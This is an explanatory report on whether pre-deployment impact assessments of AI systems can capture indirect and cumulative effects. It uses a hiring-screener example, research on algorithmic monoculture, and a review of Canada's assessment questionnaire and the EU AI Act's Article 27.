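# Can deployment impact assessments capture the second- and third-order effects of AI systems?

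## What impact assessments are, and what counts as a second- or third-order effect

An impact assessment is a structured process in which an organisation identifies the effects of a proposed system or project and decides what to do about them, usually before it takes a decision on the proposal. The best-known kind is environmental. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement for any action that significantly affects the human environment. *The Impact of Change* (Lein, 2003) describes it as the first national law of its kind, and other governments have widely copied it.

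Some governments and companies now run similar exercises on AI systems before deploying them. Some effects are fairly easy to look for at that stage. For example, a bank can test whether a credit model turns down reliable borrowers. It is much less clear whether anyone can find in advance the effects that depend on what people do once the system is running, or on how many similar systems run beside it.

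### Who completes an assessment, and for what decision

*Assembling Accountability*, from the US research institute Data & Society, compares five established kinds of impact assessment: fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy. Data & Society describes all five as combining a description of a project, an evaluation of its possible effects and an assignment of responsibility. They differ in who carries them out and what triggers them. Outside firms usually carry out human rights assessments, while US federal agencies do their own privacy assessments when they launch or change a process that handles personal information. Most assessments are done before a project begins, though some are done afterwards to investigate what went wrong.

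In one of the institute's examples, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide in 2016 whether to permit a new mixed-use development. City planners hired a consultancy, which estimated the city's costs and revenues with and without the development, and the council considered its report when weighing the proposal. The developer was the "actor" and the council was the "forum", meaning a body that can question the actor and impose consequences.

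An algorithmic impact assessment applies the same idea to software that makes or supports decisions. The organisation that builds the system or plans to use it typically answers a set of questions before launch, and the answers help determine whether to go ahead and with what safeguards.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, giving its intended uses, test results, limits and risks. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the model and the filters, tools and interface around it, though developers use the two names loosely. The developer's own staff write these cards, generally for the day of release. By then the developer has already decided to release, so the card mostly informs other people's decisions, such as a hospital's choice whether to build on the model. The developer makes its own decision through a pre-deployment review, in which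 it tests a model or an update and decides whether to release it. By Data & Society's standard, neither a voluntary card nor an internal review is enough for accountability, because the people who build the system also judge it.

Two further points from the same comparison bear on indirect effects. The first is that assessors use "impact" to mean something measurable that stands in for a harm. In hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. An assessment can easily omit a harm that nobody has a way to measure. The second is that systems also do harm when they work exactly as specified. Facial recognition that never misidentified anyone could still discourage people from attending a protest. Accuracy tests would not detect that effect, and many indirect effects are of this kind.

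### Where the "orders" of effects come from

The vocabulary of second-order effects is older than modern AI. In 1962 NASA paid the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to investigate how the space programme might change American society in the long run and how to anticipate its secondary effects. One of the resulting books was Raymond Bauer's *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), according to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*.

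Work of this kind soon became known as technology assessment, and the US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it withdrew the funding in 1995. Joe Coates, who led a National Science Foundation programme on the subject, defined the field in 1976 as the study of technology's effects on society, with emphasis on those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". *Technology Assessment*, by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), quotes that definition and gives the example of a household trash compactor that Whirlpool brought out in the 1970s without fully assessing its environmental and social implications. Worries about waste disposal led to bad press and local bans, and the company withdrew the product.

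Coates also provided the field's standard illustration, a chain of six orders of effects from television, which Porter (1995) reproduces in *Technology Assessment*. First, television gives people entertainment at home. Second, they stay in more and go less to clubs and bars. Third, neighbours meet less often and know each other less well. Fourth, they find it hard to unite over common problems. Fifth, family members rely on each other for most of their psychological needs. Sixth, some couples divorce because spouses cannot meet those needs. Porter calls the exercise "semi-serious" and notes that Coates's chains for the automobile and the refrigerator also end in divorce at the sixth order. Each link is a plausible guess, but a long enough chain can connect almost any invention to almost any outcome, which is a good reason not to trace effects through many orders.

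A separate literature, on the environmental effects of information technology, divides them into three orders. Hilty and Aebischer (2015), in *ICT for Sustainability*, trace the scheme to a 2001 OECD report by Berkhout and Hertin. In the version that Hilty, Köhler and colleagues (2006) give in *Rebound effects of progress in information technology*, first-order effects come from making, running and scrapping the hardware. Second-order effects arise when its use changes another process, such as transport, and third-order effects arise when behaviour and economic structures adapt to that change. For example, in every scenario of their simulations of European policy up to 2020, information technology that made traffic more efficient also increased its volume, because people used the time they saved to travel more. Economists call this a rebound effect. The terms are still in official use. The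 International Telecommunication Union's July 2025 method for estimating how digital technology changes other sectors' greenhouse gas emissions covers "second order" and "higher order" effects.

Authors classify effects differently. In *Technology Assessment*, Black (1971) defines a first-order consequence as the result an agency set out to achieve, and second-order consequences as the by-products it was not seeking. Lein separates what an action causes directly from what it induces.

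| | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | The intended result | By-products, mostly unwanted | (no such category) |
| Lein | Changes directly due to the action | Changes that the action or its direct effects induce | (no such category) |
| Hilty and colleagues | Effects of making, running and scrapping hardware | Changes in other processes that use the technology | Adaptation of behaviour and economic structures |
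| Usage adopted here | Effects on the people the system directly serves or judges | Effects of people's or organisations' responses | Resulting changes in an institution, market or norm |

These definitions differ enough to cause confusion. If hiring software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, Black would call the rejection a second-order consequence because no employer wants it. Lein would call it first-order because the software causes it directly. Hilty and colleagues would probably call it second-order because they reserve "first-order" for the effects of hardware.

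Other writers don't number effects. Clarke (2025) uses "impacts" for direct negative effects and "implications" for indirect ones. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) sort AI evaluations by whether they examine the system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, or its effect on wider systems such as the economy. With misinformation, for instance, an evaluator can check whether a model produces false statements, whether users believe them, and whether public trust in shared media suffers. Most of the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 tested capabilities, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact.

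In this report, a first-order effect is the system's effect on the people it directly serves or judges. A second-order effect arises because people or organisations respond to the system or to its first-order effects. A third-order effect is a change in an institution, market or norm that follows from second-order effects. Hilty and Aebischer object that three-order schemes confuse kinds of effect with levels of description, since a saving in one household and its disappearance in the national total are the same events described at two scales. That seems right, and the border between the second and third orders is sometimes arguable. The border between the first and second is clearer, because it depends on whether the harm comes about through somebody's response to the system.

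A cumulative effect is one that many systems or projects produce together, though each one's share may be small. It can occur at any order, and an assessment of a single product can miss it. For example, the average mobile phone in Switzerland weighed over 350 grams in 1990 and about 80 in 2005, so an assessment of a single handset would have recorded an improvement. But Hilty and colleagues report that the total mass of phones rose eightfold, because many more people had one. Environmental law has its own definitions of indirect and cumulative effects.

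### A hiring screener, followed through three orders

Suppose an employer installs an AI screener that scores written applications. It wrongly rejects a good applicant, which is a first-order effect. Applicants learn that a machine reads their CVs and rewrite them to suit it, which is a second-order effect. Employers then find that every application looks well matched to the job and stop trusting written applications, a third-order effect that changes how a labour market works. There is evidence for each step, but its quality varies.

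*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated audit of wrongful rejection using real CVs and job advertisements. Eleven AI models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates in each of ten jobs, half of them strong matches and half moderate, and nine of the models scored the applications. In the worst pairing, where a model the screener disfavoured wrote the strong candidates' letters and one it favoured wrote their rivals', about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost out purely because of which model wrote the letters. No employer took part. The preference for particular models' letters weakened considerably when the screener could also see the CVs, but strong candidates still lost places.

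Applicants have a reason to adapt to AI screening. In simulated shortlisting across 24 occupations, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that candidates whose CVs were written by the same model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written CVs. There is also evidence that people change how they present themselves to an AI. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people who believe an AI will assess them present themselves as more analytical, because they expect it to value that. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach to the task at 6.00 on a seven-point analytical scale, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a human.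 In another experiment, people who described themselves without an assessor also presented themselves as less analytical than those who expected an AI. These studies measured self-presentation, which is similar to rewriting a CV but not the same.

The best evidence on employers' trust comes from Freelancer.com, an online labour market that in April 2023 gave some workers a one-click AI tool for writing cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed more than five million applications over eight months. Before the tool was introduced, a letter tailored to the job predicted a reply from the employer. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which. Employers relied more on workers' past records instead. The correlation between replies and the platform's reputation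 score rose by 22%, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no record.

The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Cui and colleagues detected no change in overall hiring or wages, a result they call preliminary. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same platform to model a market in which written applications carry no information. In that market, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. The two findings are compatible, because total hiring can hold steady while more of the jobs go to less able workers, but the second comes from a simulation.

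None of these studies covers the whole chain. The trigger on Freelancer.com was a writing tool for applicants, not a screener for employers, and the applicants in Pagan and colleagues' audit were already using AI to write. The loss of trust also builds up partly across many deployments, so one employer's screener would hardly change how a labour market treats CVs, and its maker could truthfully say so in an impact assessment.

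### Four ways to miss an effect

Porter breaks a technology assessment into ten steps. The first is to set the bounds of the study. Three later steps, which he regards as the core, are to answer "what might result?", "how much is likely?" and "so what?", in that order. An assessment can go wrong at each of these steps, as the example of the hiring screener shows.

- Scope failure: the assessors never asked about the effect, or left the relevant system out. The employer's form covers only error rates, so applicants' behaviour never comes up.
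- Identification failure: the effect was within scope, but nobody thought of it. The form has a question about applicants' behaviour, and it occurs to no one that they will rewrite their CVs.
- Estimation failure: the assessors named the effect but badly misjudged its likelihood or size. They expect a few applicants to rewrite their CVs, and most do.
- Response failure: the assessors foresaw the effect and judged it serious, but the decision did not change. They warn that written applications will lose their value, and the employer launches the screener as planned.

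Strictly, an indirect harm is "unforeseen" only when an assessment failed to identify it, though people often use the word more loosely when such harms come to light. Black describes a trial assessment of teaching technology by a committee of the US National Academy of Engineering. Its members acknowledged that a complete study would cover all educational institutions, but they limited theirs to higher education because most of their own experience was there. If the technology had gone on to harm primary schools, the committee would have missed it because it had knowingly left those schools out. Even when a harm is foreseen, nothing may be done about it. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that markets may ignore effects that spill over onto others, and that legislators often want evidence of harm before they will act.

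The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better questionnaire can correct a scope failure, and a more varied group of assessors may think of effects that engineers would not. Estimates improve with data, much of which exists only after launch. If a company foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway, somebody must have the power to delay or refuse the launch.

The failures are harder to tell apart from outside than to define. A system card may omit CV rewriting because of a scope failure, an identification failure, or a team's decision to leave it out of the published version after discussing it at length. Outsiders would need drafts, minutes or testimony from people who took part to know which.

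## Theoretical reasons to expect indirect effects to be missed, and the replies

Several writers have argued that even a careful and imaginative assessment would miss many indirect effects. Their arguments, some stronger than others, concern the number of possible effects, the timing of the assessment, the number of systems in use, the limits of measurement and the interests of the firms that conduct it.

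### Too many branches

The simplest argument is that possible effects multiply with each order, while any given chain of effects becomes less likely. Suppose that a deployment has five possible effects, that each effect can lead to five more, and that each link has a 70% chance of occurring. Three orders then give 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 possible effects, and any chain of three links has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The assessor would face a long list of effects, most of which would never happen.

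| | Possible effects | Chance of each | Expected number that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Second order | 25 | 49% | about 12 |
| Third order | 125 | 34% | about 43 |

Assessors probably should not stop at the first order, even if everything beyond it is speculative. On the invented numbers in the last column of the table, an assessor who stopped there would ignore more than nine-tenths of what the system went on to cause. But errors compound along a chain. If the true chance of each link lies somewhere between 50% and 90%, the chance of all three lies somewhere between 12.5% and 73%. That range is too wide to be much use, so an assessor could think of every link and still commit an estimation failure.

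One reply is that many of the 155 items are of the same kind. People adapt to whatever scores them, and organisations tend to buy the same few products, so similar effects recur across systems. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts large-scale AI risks into four levels. One widely used model can spread the same error through hiring, lending and content moderation. Several models trained on similar data can fail together, as when financial firms' models all sell at once. A model built into a social media platform can create a feedback loop between what people click and what they see. A model built into an institution can entrench the institution's past mistakes, as when predictive policing directs officers according to biased records. Working through four headings is much easier than drawing a tree, but the headings only show an assessor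 where to look. The paper itself treats partly unpredictable outcomes as a mark of systemic risk.

Another reply is that an unlikely effect can still justify a precaution. If a safeguard costs £50,000 and would reliably prevent a loss of £1 million, it is worth buying whenever the loss is more than 5% likely. A chain with a 34% chance is well above that threshold, and many longer chains would be too. But this reasoning requires an estimate of the loss, which is often hardest to make for third-order effects, and nobody can afford a separate safeguard for each of 155 branches. It works best for precautions that cover many branches at once, such as trying a screener with a few employers before selling it to hundreds.

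### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A developer completes a pre-deployment assessment in the early stage, before anyone has reacted to the system.

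Supporters of impact assessment accept the half of the dilemma that says late changes are difficult, and use it to argue for assessing early. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) says one of the two main aims of assessment is to make builders think about impacts before risks become "too costly to correct". Selbst, a law professor, compares the problem to technical debt, the programmers' term for early shortcuts that are harder to fix later. Assessing early still leaves the other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing effects. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, observe that different impacts become visible at different times, so early and late assessments will find different sets of impacts.

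Some evidence suggests the dilemma is less serious for software, which is easier to alter than a motorway. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* how researchers found that commercial facial recognition systems were least accurate on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the products the researchers had named than in products they had not audited, so it seems companies can repair a deployed system when public criticism embarrasses them.

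But that was a first-order error in the companies' own code. A developer cannot change other people's habits by updating its software. If Freelancer.com withdrew its cover-letter tool, applicants could still use other AI tools, and employers would have little reason to start trusting letters again. The dilemma is therefore probably mild for first-order effects and much more severe for second- and third-order effects. It is also a stronger argument against relying on a single early assessment than against repeated ones.

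### Many small shares

Suppose the same people apply to three employers, each of which rejects 20% of them. If the employers decide independently, all three reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the applicants. If they use one model with one cut-off, they reject the same people, and the share rises to 20%. If their models partly overlap, the share is somewhere in between. Each employer's own rejection rate is 20% in every case, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records. Environmental assessors have a similar problem when many small projects affect one river.

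Researchers call this situation an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop, and its result, in which each person gets the same answer everywhere, outcome homogenisation. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that outcomes become more alike whenever systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, even if the systems differ. One reason to expect such sharing is that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems, as Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pluralism*.

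The best test on real decisions is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers about 4.2 million applications, made by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model trained on how the employer's existing staff played them either recommended the applicant or did not. The researchers count "not recommended" as a rejection. They do not know what the employers did next, but with an average of 2,404 applications per job, few employers could have looked much beyond the recommended applicants.

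Of the people who applied to four jobs, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. Both figures are higher than independent decisions would produce, and Bommasani and colleagues found an excess at every number of applications. The 10% figure is more reliable because nearly 36,000 people applied to four jobs, while the 4% figure represents only about 21 of 522 applicants.

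It is less clear how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison seems limited, because the economists designed their CVs to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weak applicants collect more rejections than expected by chance, even from employers that decide independently. The researchers acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality.

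The researchers do have evidence that applicants were not rejected by every model. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its models, which gave results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. In a simulation where people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

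A vendor could run this kind of check itself, because it holds results for the same person at many employers. But pooling results across jobs can hide other harms. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Every racial group passed this test when all the jobs were pooled. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs failed for Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

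*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the main reply, which is that an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. Suppose 100 people apply to three employers with ten jobs each. If the employers share a model that screens out 20% of applicants, the same 20 people never reach a human reader. If each employer screens out 20% independently, this happens to 0.8 people on average. But in both cases 30 people get jobs and 70 do not. The contrast between 0.8% and 20% holds if every employer accepts everyone above a fixed score, but then the number of jobs would depend on the software.

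This is a good objection to the claim that monoculture makes more people unemployed, but it is weaker against other versions of the worry. Hedden and Raghavan agree that sharing a model would probably change who goes without a job, although they find no general reason to expect it to shut out whole social groups more often. They also concede a small exception, that searches may fail if every firm pursues the same candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) starts from a market in which every firm interviews the top scorers, so each applicant gets the same interview decision from all of them. Bommasani and colleagues note that some people may respond to repeated rejection by giving up looking for work, which would be a second-order effect that no single employer had caused.

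Monoculture may also lower the quality of hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each choose between a private method of ranking candidates and a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does. Yet in some cases the two firms together hire weaker people than if both had kept their own methods, because two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice. Each firm's impact assessment would correctly report an improvement. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the loss in this model is modest, that real employers' errors overlap anyway, and that a shared algorithm could combine many independent assessments, though they are unsure whether anyone would build such an algorithm.

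They think a different objection is stronger. When everyone relies on the same record, an option that has bad luck early on may never be tried again. In their simulation, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options of unknown quality, each taking the one with the better record so far. The group as a whole failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw one common record than when separate groups kept their own. In hiring, this would mean that no employer ever discovers some good candidates. The simulation had only two options and no employers, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

 

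The small-share problem is the most serious theoretical objection to assessing one product at a time. It predicts that these assessments will fail because their scope is too narrow, which can be fixed, but only by an assessor who can see many employers' results.

### What nobody measures

Data & Society pointed out that an "impact" is a measurable stand-in for a harm. Metcalf and colleagues, most of whom worked at the same institute, add that assessors tend to find the impacts for which good metrics already exist. US researchers have developed many ways to measure disparities between the groups that employment law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability, so assessors are most likely to report those disparities. Kozlowska (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives the example of a company that requires its face recognition model's accuracy to differ by no more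 than 10% between groups. The company could meet that target without learning anything about the distress or lost income of people whom the system repeatedly fails to recognise.

Metcalf and colleagues illustrate the gap with a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned on its role in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. The consultants organised their 2018 report around rights such as security and privacy. One impact they listed was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis, in which some 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The consultants were writing after the violence, so they did not need to predict it. The omission is evidence that a set of categories can leave out even a widely known harm.

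Assessment is also circular, a problem Metcalf and colleagues call the "assessor's regress". An assessment is complete if it covers all the harms, but assessors find out what the harms are by doing an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues think that only an outside body with the power to demand changes can end the regress, by bringing together technical experts, social scientists and the people affected until they agree that the list of harms is adequate. That would probably produce a longer list, but even a varied group can share a blind spot and agree on an incomplete one.

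The argument applies best to what assessors can measure at a given moment, since metrics improve. Cui and colleagues measured employers' loss of trust in cover letters, and Bommasani and colleagues measured rejection by every employer. Both needed data from systems already in use, which is Collingridge's problem that a technology's effects are hard to know before it is widely used. Until a metric exists, an assessor can describe a harm in words.

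### What firms know, and what they would rather not know

Selbst argues that impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects are uncertain and its builders know the most about them but have too little incentive to find out more. He thinks AI fits this description. But it follows that firms with too little incentive to investigate will carry out the assessments.

Selbst expects firms to reinterpret impact assessment in terms of their own priorities. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that companies facing anti-discrimination law set up offices and training schemes that courts then accepted as evidence of compliance, whether or not the workplace had become fairer. This can happen without bad faith, because staff translate a question about social harm into one about legal risk or product quality, which they know how to answer.

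Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, describe a more troubling incentive. A company can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about or could have foreseen, so it has a reason not to look for them. Bommasani and colleagues have a similar worry. Pymetrics voluntarily gave them its data and had no power to veto their findings, and they fear the results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

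Firms sometimes have reason to anticipate indirect effects. Some worry about their reputations, and an indirect effect can hurt a firm's own product, as bans on trash compactors hurt Whirlpool's. The effects firms neglect are likely to be those on outsiders. A screening vendor has a commercial reason to care whether employers trust its scores, but much less reason to count the applicants whom every client rejects.

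Selbst's premise about knowledge also fits direct effects better than indirect ones. The builders know their training data and error rates, but they have no special knowledge of how applicants will rewrite their CVs or what rival employers will buy.

He thinks assessments will improve designs only at firms that already feel some social obligation, but can still produce useful records at other firms. For that purpose he prefers open questions to tick-boxes, because a fixed list covers only the problems its drafters already had in mind. He cites a satirical paper in which an algorithm passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency even though it chooses which elderly people to turn into food. If developers explain their choices in their own words, investigators can later trace an unexpected harm to the choice that led to it. This might keep the harm from happening again, although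 it would not prevent the first occurrence.

### How many harms are unforeseeable?

Christian Sandvig, co-author of an early paper on auditing algorithms, raised the most basic doubt in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He distinguished the harms of algorithms that people can foresee from those they cannot, and said he feared the second group was "quite large". He observed that many scandals involved outcomes no one would have wanted. An assessment might have made the developers think harder, he said, but it was difficult to imagine anyone foreseeing some of the results.

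Sandvig presented this as a worry and gave no count. His evidence also supports a weaker conclusion than his, because somebody may have expected an outcome that no one wanted. In Myanmar, according to a report that Selbst cites, civil society groups and researchers repeatedly tried to alert Facebook that hate groups were using the platform. Their warnings suggest that a company's surprise is poor evidence that a harm was unforeseeable, although they came after the platform was in use and so do not show that anyone could have foreseen the harm before launch.

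An assessor can also foresee an effect by naming its mechanism without predicting a specific event, just as a regulator can know that one bank's failure can set off others without knowing which bank will fail. An employer might write, "If our competitors adopt this screener, the same people may be turned away everywhere, so we will ask the vendor each year how many applicants none of its clients accepted." This identifies the effect and a way to monitor it. *Picking on the Same Person* set out the mechanism more than three years before Bommasani and colleagues published their evidence from real hiring, although the vendor's screening was already under way.

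Watkins and colleagues accept that any assessment will miss some harms, and argue that institutions therefore also need procedures for redress. Their argument seems right however large Sandvig's second group turns out to be.

Its size cannot be settled by theory. Once a harm is known, almost anyone can fit it under a heading as broad as "monoculture" or "feedback loop". That known types cover past harms is therefore weak evidence that assessors would have thought of those harms in time. Finding out would require predictions written before launch and a record of what happened afterwards. The same records would show how far off the estimates were and whether a warning ever changed a decision.

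## What the assessment templates ask

Scope failure is the easiest of the four failures to check from outside, because many templates are public, so anyone can see which effects they omit.

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 38 methods for assessing the impact of AI. Most of the methods concentrated on human rights and ethics, and the reviewers found that templates failed to cover the full range of effects, including economic, environmental and democratic ones. Of the three templates compared here, the Canadian government's gives points for each answer, the EU's is a short list of contents required by law, and Bogucka and colleagues' provides broad headings for assessors to fill in.

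### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. Its May 2026 guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, gives the number of questions and the points available in each area.

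| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk answers add up to a raw score. If the project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the raw score is reduced by 15%. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project at one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I ("little to no impact"), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and on how far a human must take part in decisions.

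A project with a raw score of 48 is at 28% of the maximum, which is Level II. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the project drops to Level I. Most of the mitigation points are for data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy, so a department can earn the reduction without doing anything about indirect effects. In principle, it could also earn the reduction without any points for consultation, which accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points.

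The Secretariat also tells departments to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about. But it seems like a mistake for risk questions, because an effect that nobody has studied then counts as small. Indirect effects are often unknown before launch, so the rule is likely to understate them in particular.

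*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of every question as of spring 2025, in the same thirteen sections that the 2026 guide describes. Most questions are about the department, its data or its "clients", meaning the people whose cases it decides. But a few concern second-order effects. One asks whether the project will have "major impacts on staff, either in terms of their numbers or their roles". Another asks whether malicious actors might exploit the system, for instance to commit fraud. A third asks whether the department trains people about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

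The form also asks about effects on ecosystems and how long the effects of a decision could last, with answers that range from "brief" to "perpetual". The phrase "downstream impacts" appears once, in a question for departments whose tests found that their system works better for some groups than for others. They must answer yes or no to whether they have "considered and addressed" the downstream impacts of that difference, and the question has no space to say what the impacts are.

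Departments must describe any "positive impacts on clients and Canadian society", but no question covers negative impacts on society. The questions about rights, equality, health and economic interests all refer to effects on "individuals", although the Secretariat's guide describes the assessment as covering communities too. A department could mention a social harm in one of the free-text boxes, but the form doesn't prompt it to.

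The template has no question about effects that build up across organisations. A department must say who developed its system and whether it is a commercial product, but not who else uses it. Because departments publish their results, the Secretariat could in principle count how many have bought the same software. But the count would cover only the federal government, and a screening vendor may have most of its customers elsewhere.

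Canada's rules on reassessment are better. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development, and suggests more frequent reviews where the system's surroundings change quickly. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to have a process for monitoring "unintentional outcomes". These rules are a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma. But a review that repeats the same questions will probably miss the same effects, so finding them depends largely on whether the monitoring looks beyond the questionnaire.

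### The EU's six required items

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system might affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The law calls an organisation that uses a system a "deployer" and the one that supplies it a "provider". According to the text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an assessment must contain:

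- a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it intends to use the system
- the categories of people and groups "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context"
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

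The third item is broader than Canada's "clients". Under it, a public employer that installs a hiring screener could list people who decide not to apply because they have heard that a machine will judge them. Those people would be hard to fit on the Canadian form. But the article never mentions changes in behaviour, so the employer could also list only "applicants".

Other indirect effects fit the list less easily. The item about time covers how long the deployer will use the system, not how long the harm might last, and no item covers other organisations' systems. The word "likely" may also exclude many indirect effects. Article 27 sets no threshold for it, but a deployer who read it as "more likely than not" could leave out a third-order effect even if each link leading to it was probable.

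Complaints are a poor remedy for third-order effects. An applicant who thinks a screener misjudged her can complain to the employer. But if employers in general stop trusting written applications, no single employer is responsible, and it isn't clear who would complain or to whom.

The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is in none of these groups, so it could install a hiring screener without completing the assessment. Canada's questionnaire would not apply either, because it is for federal departments. For most private hiring, the law's scope is therefore a bigger problem than the wording of the two forms, because no one has to complete them.

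A deployer that completes the assessment must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the regulator's approval. The deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six items has changed, so the organisation that would have to do the extra work also decides whether it is needed.

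None of this is in force yet. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July, and deployers' assessments will begin on 2 December 2027. The law also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a consultation on a draft, so questions about indirect effects could still be added.

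Canada's scoring adds points into a total, so low scores in some areas can offset a severe risk in another. The method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note advising EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance, avoids this problem. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without using numbers or averaging across rights, so a severe risk to one right stays visible however mild the others are.

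### A template with a heading for systemic effects

Two widely used frameworks have a broader scope on paper. One is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes a "Map" function for identifying a system's risks in its particular context. According to Bogucka and colleagues, the framework suggests assessing effects on individuals, groups, organisations and society. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which requires a process for assessing consequences for individuals, groups and societies throughout a system's life. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

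Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs wanted a single template that would satisfy both frameworks and the AI Act. They drafted it with two compliance experts, then held half-hour individual sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. After each batch of participants, usually four or five people, they revised the template to fix the most common problems.

Early participants asked for more about how the system would perform in use and who its users were. The template gained a section on evaluation at each stage of a system's life and another on limitations, which could include misuse arising from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This is one of the few phrases in these documents that mentions both people's behaviour and other systems. But it concerns misuse, which doesn't include an applicant rewriting her CV to suit a screener.

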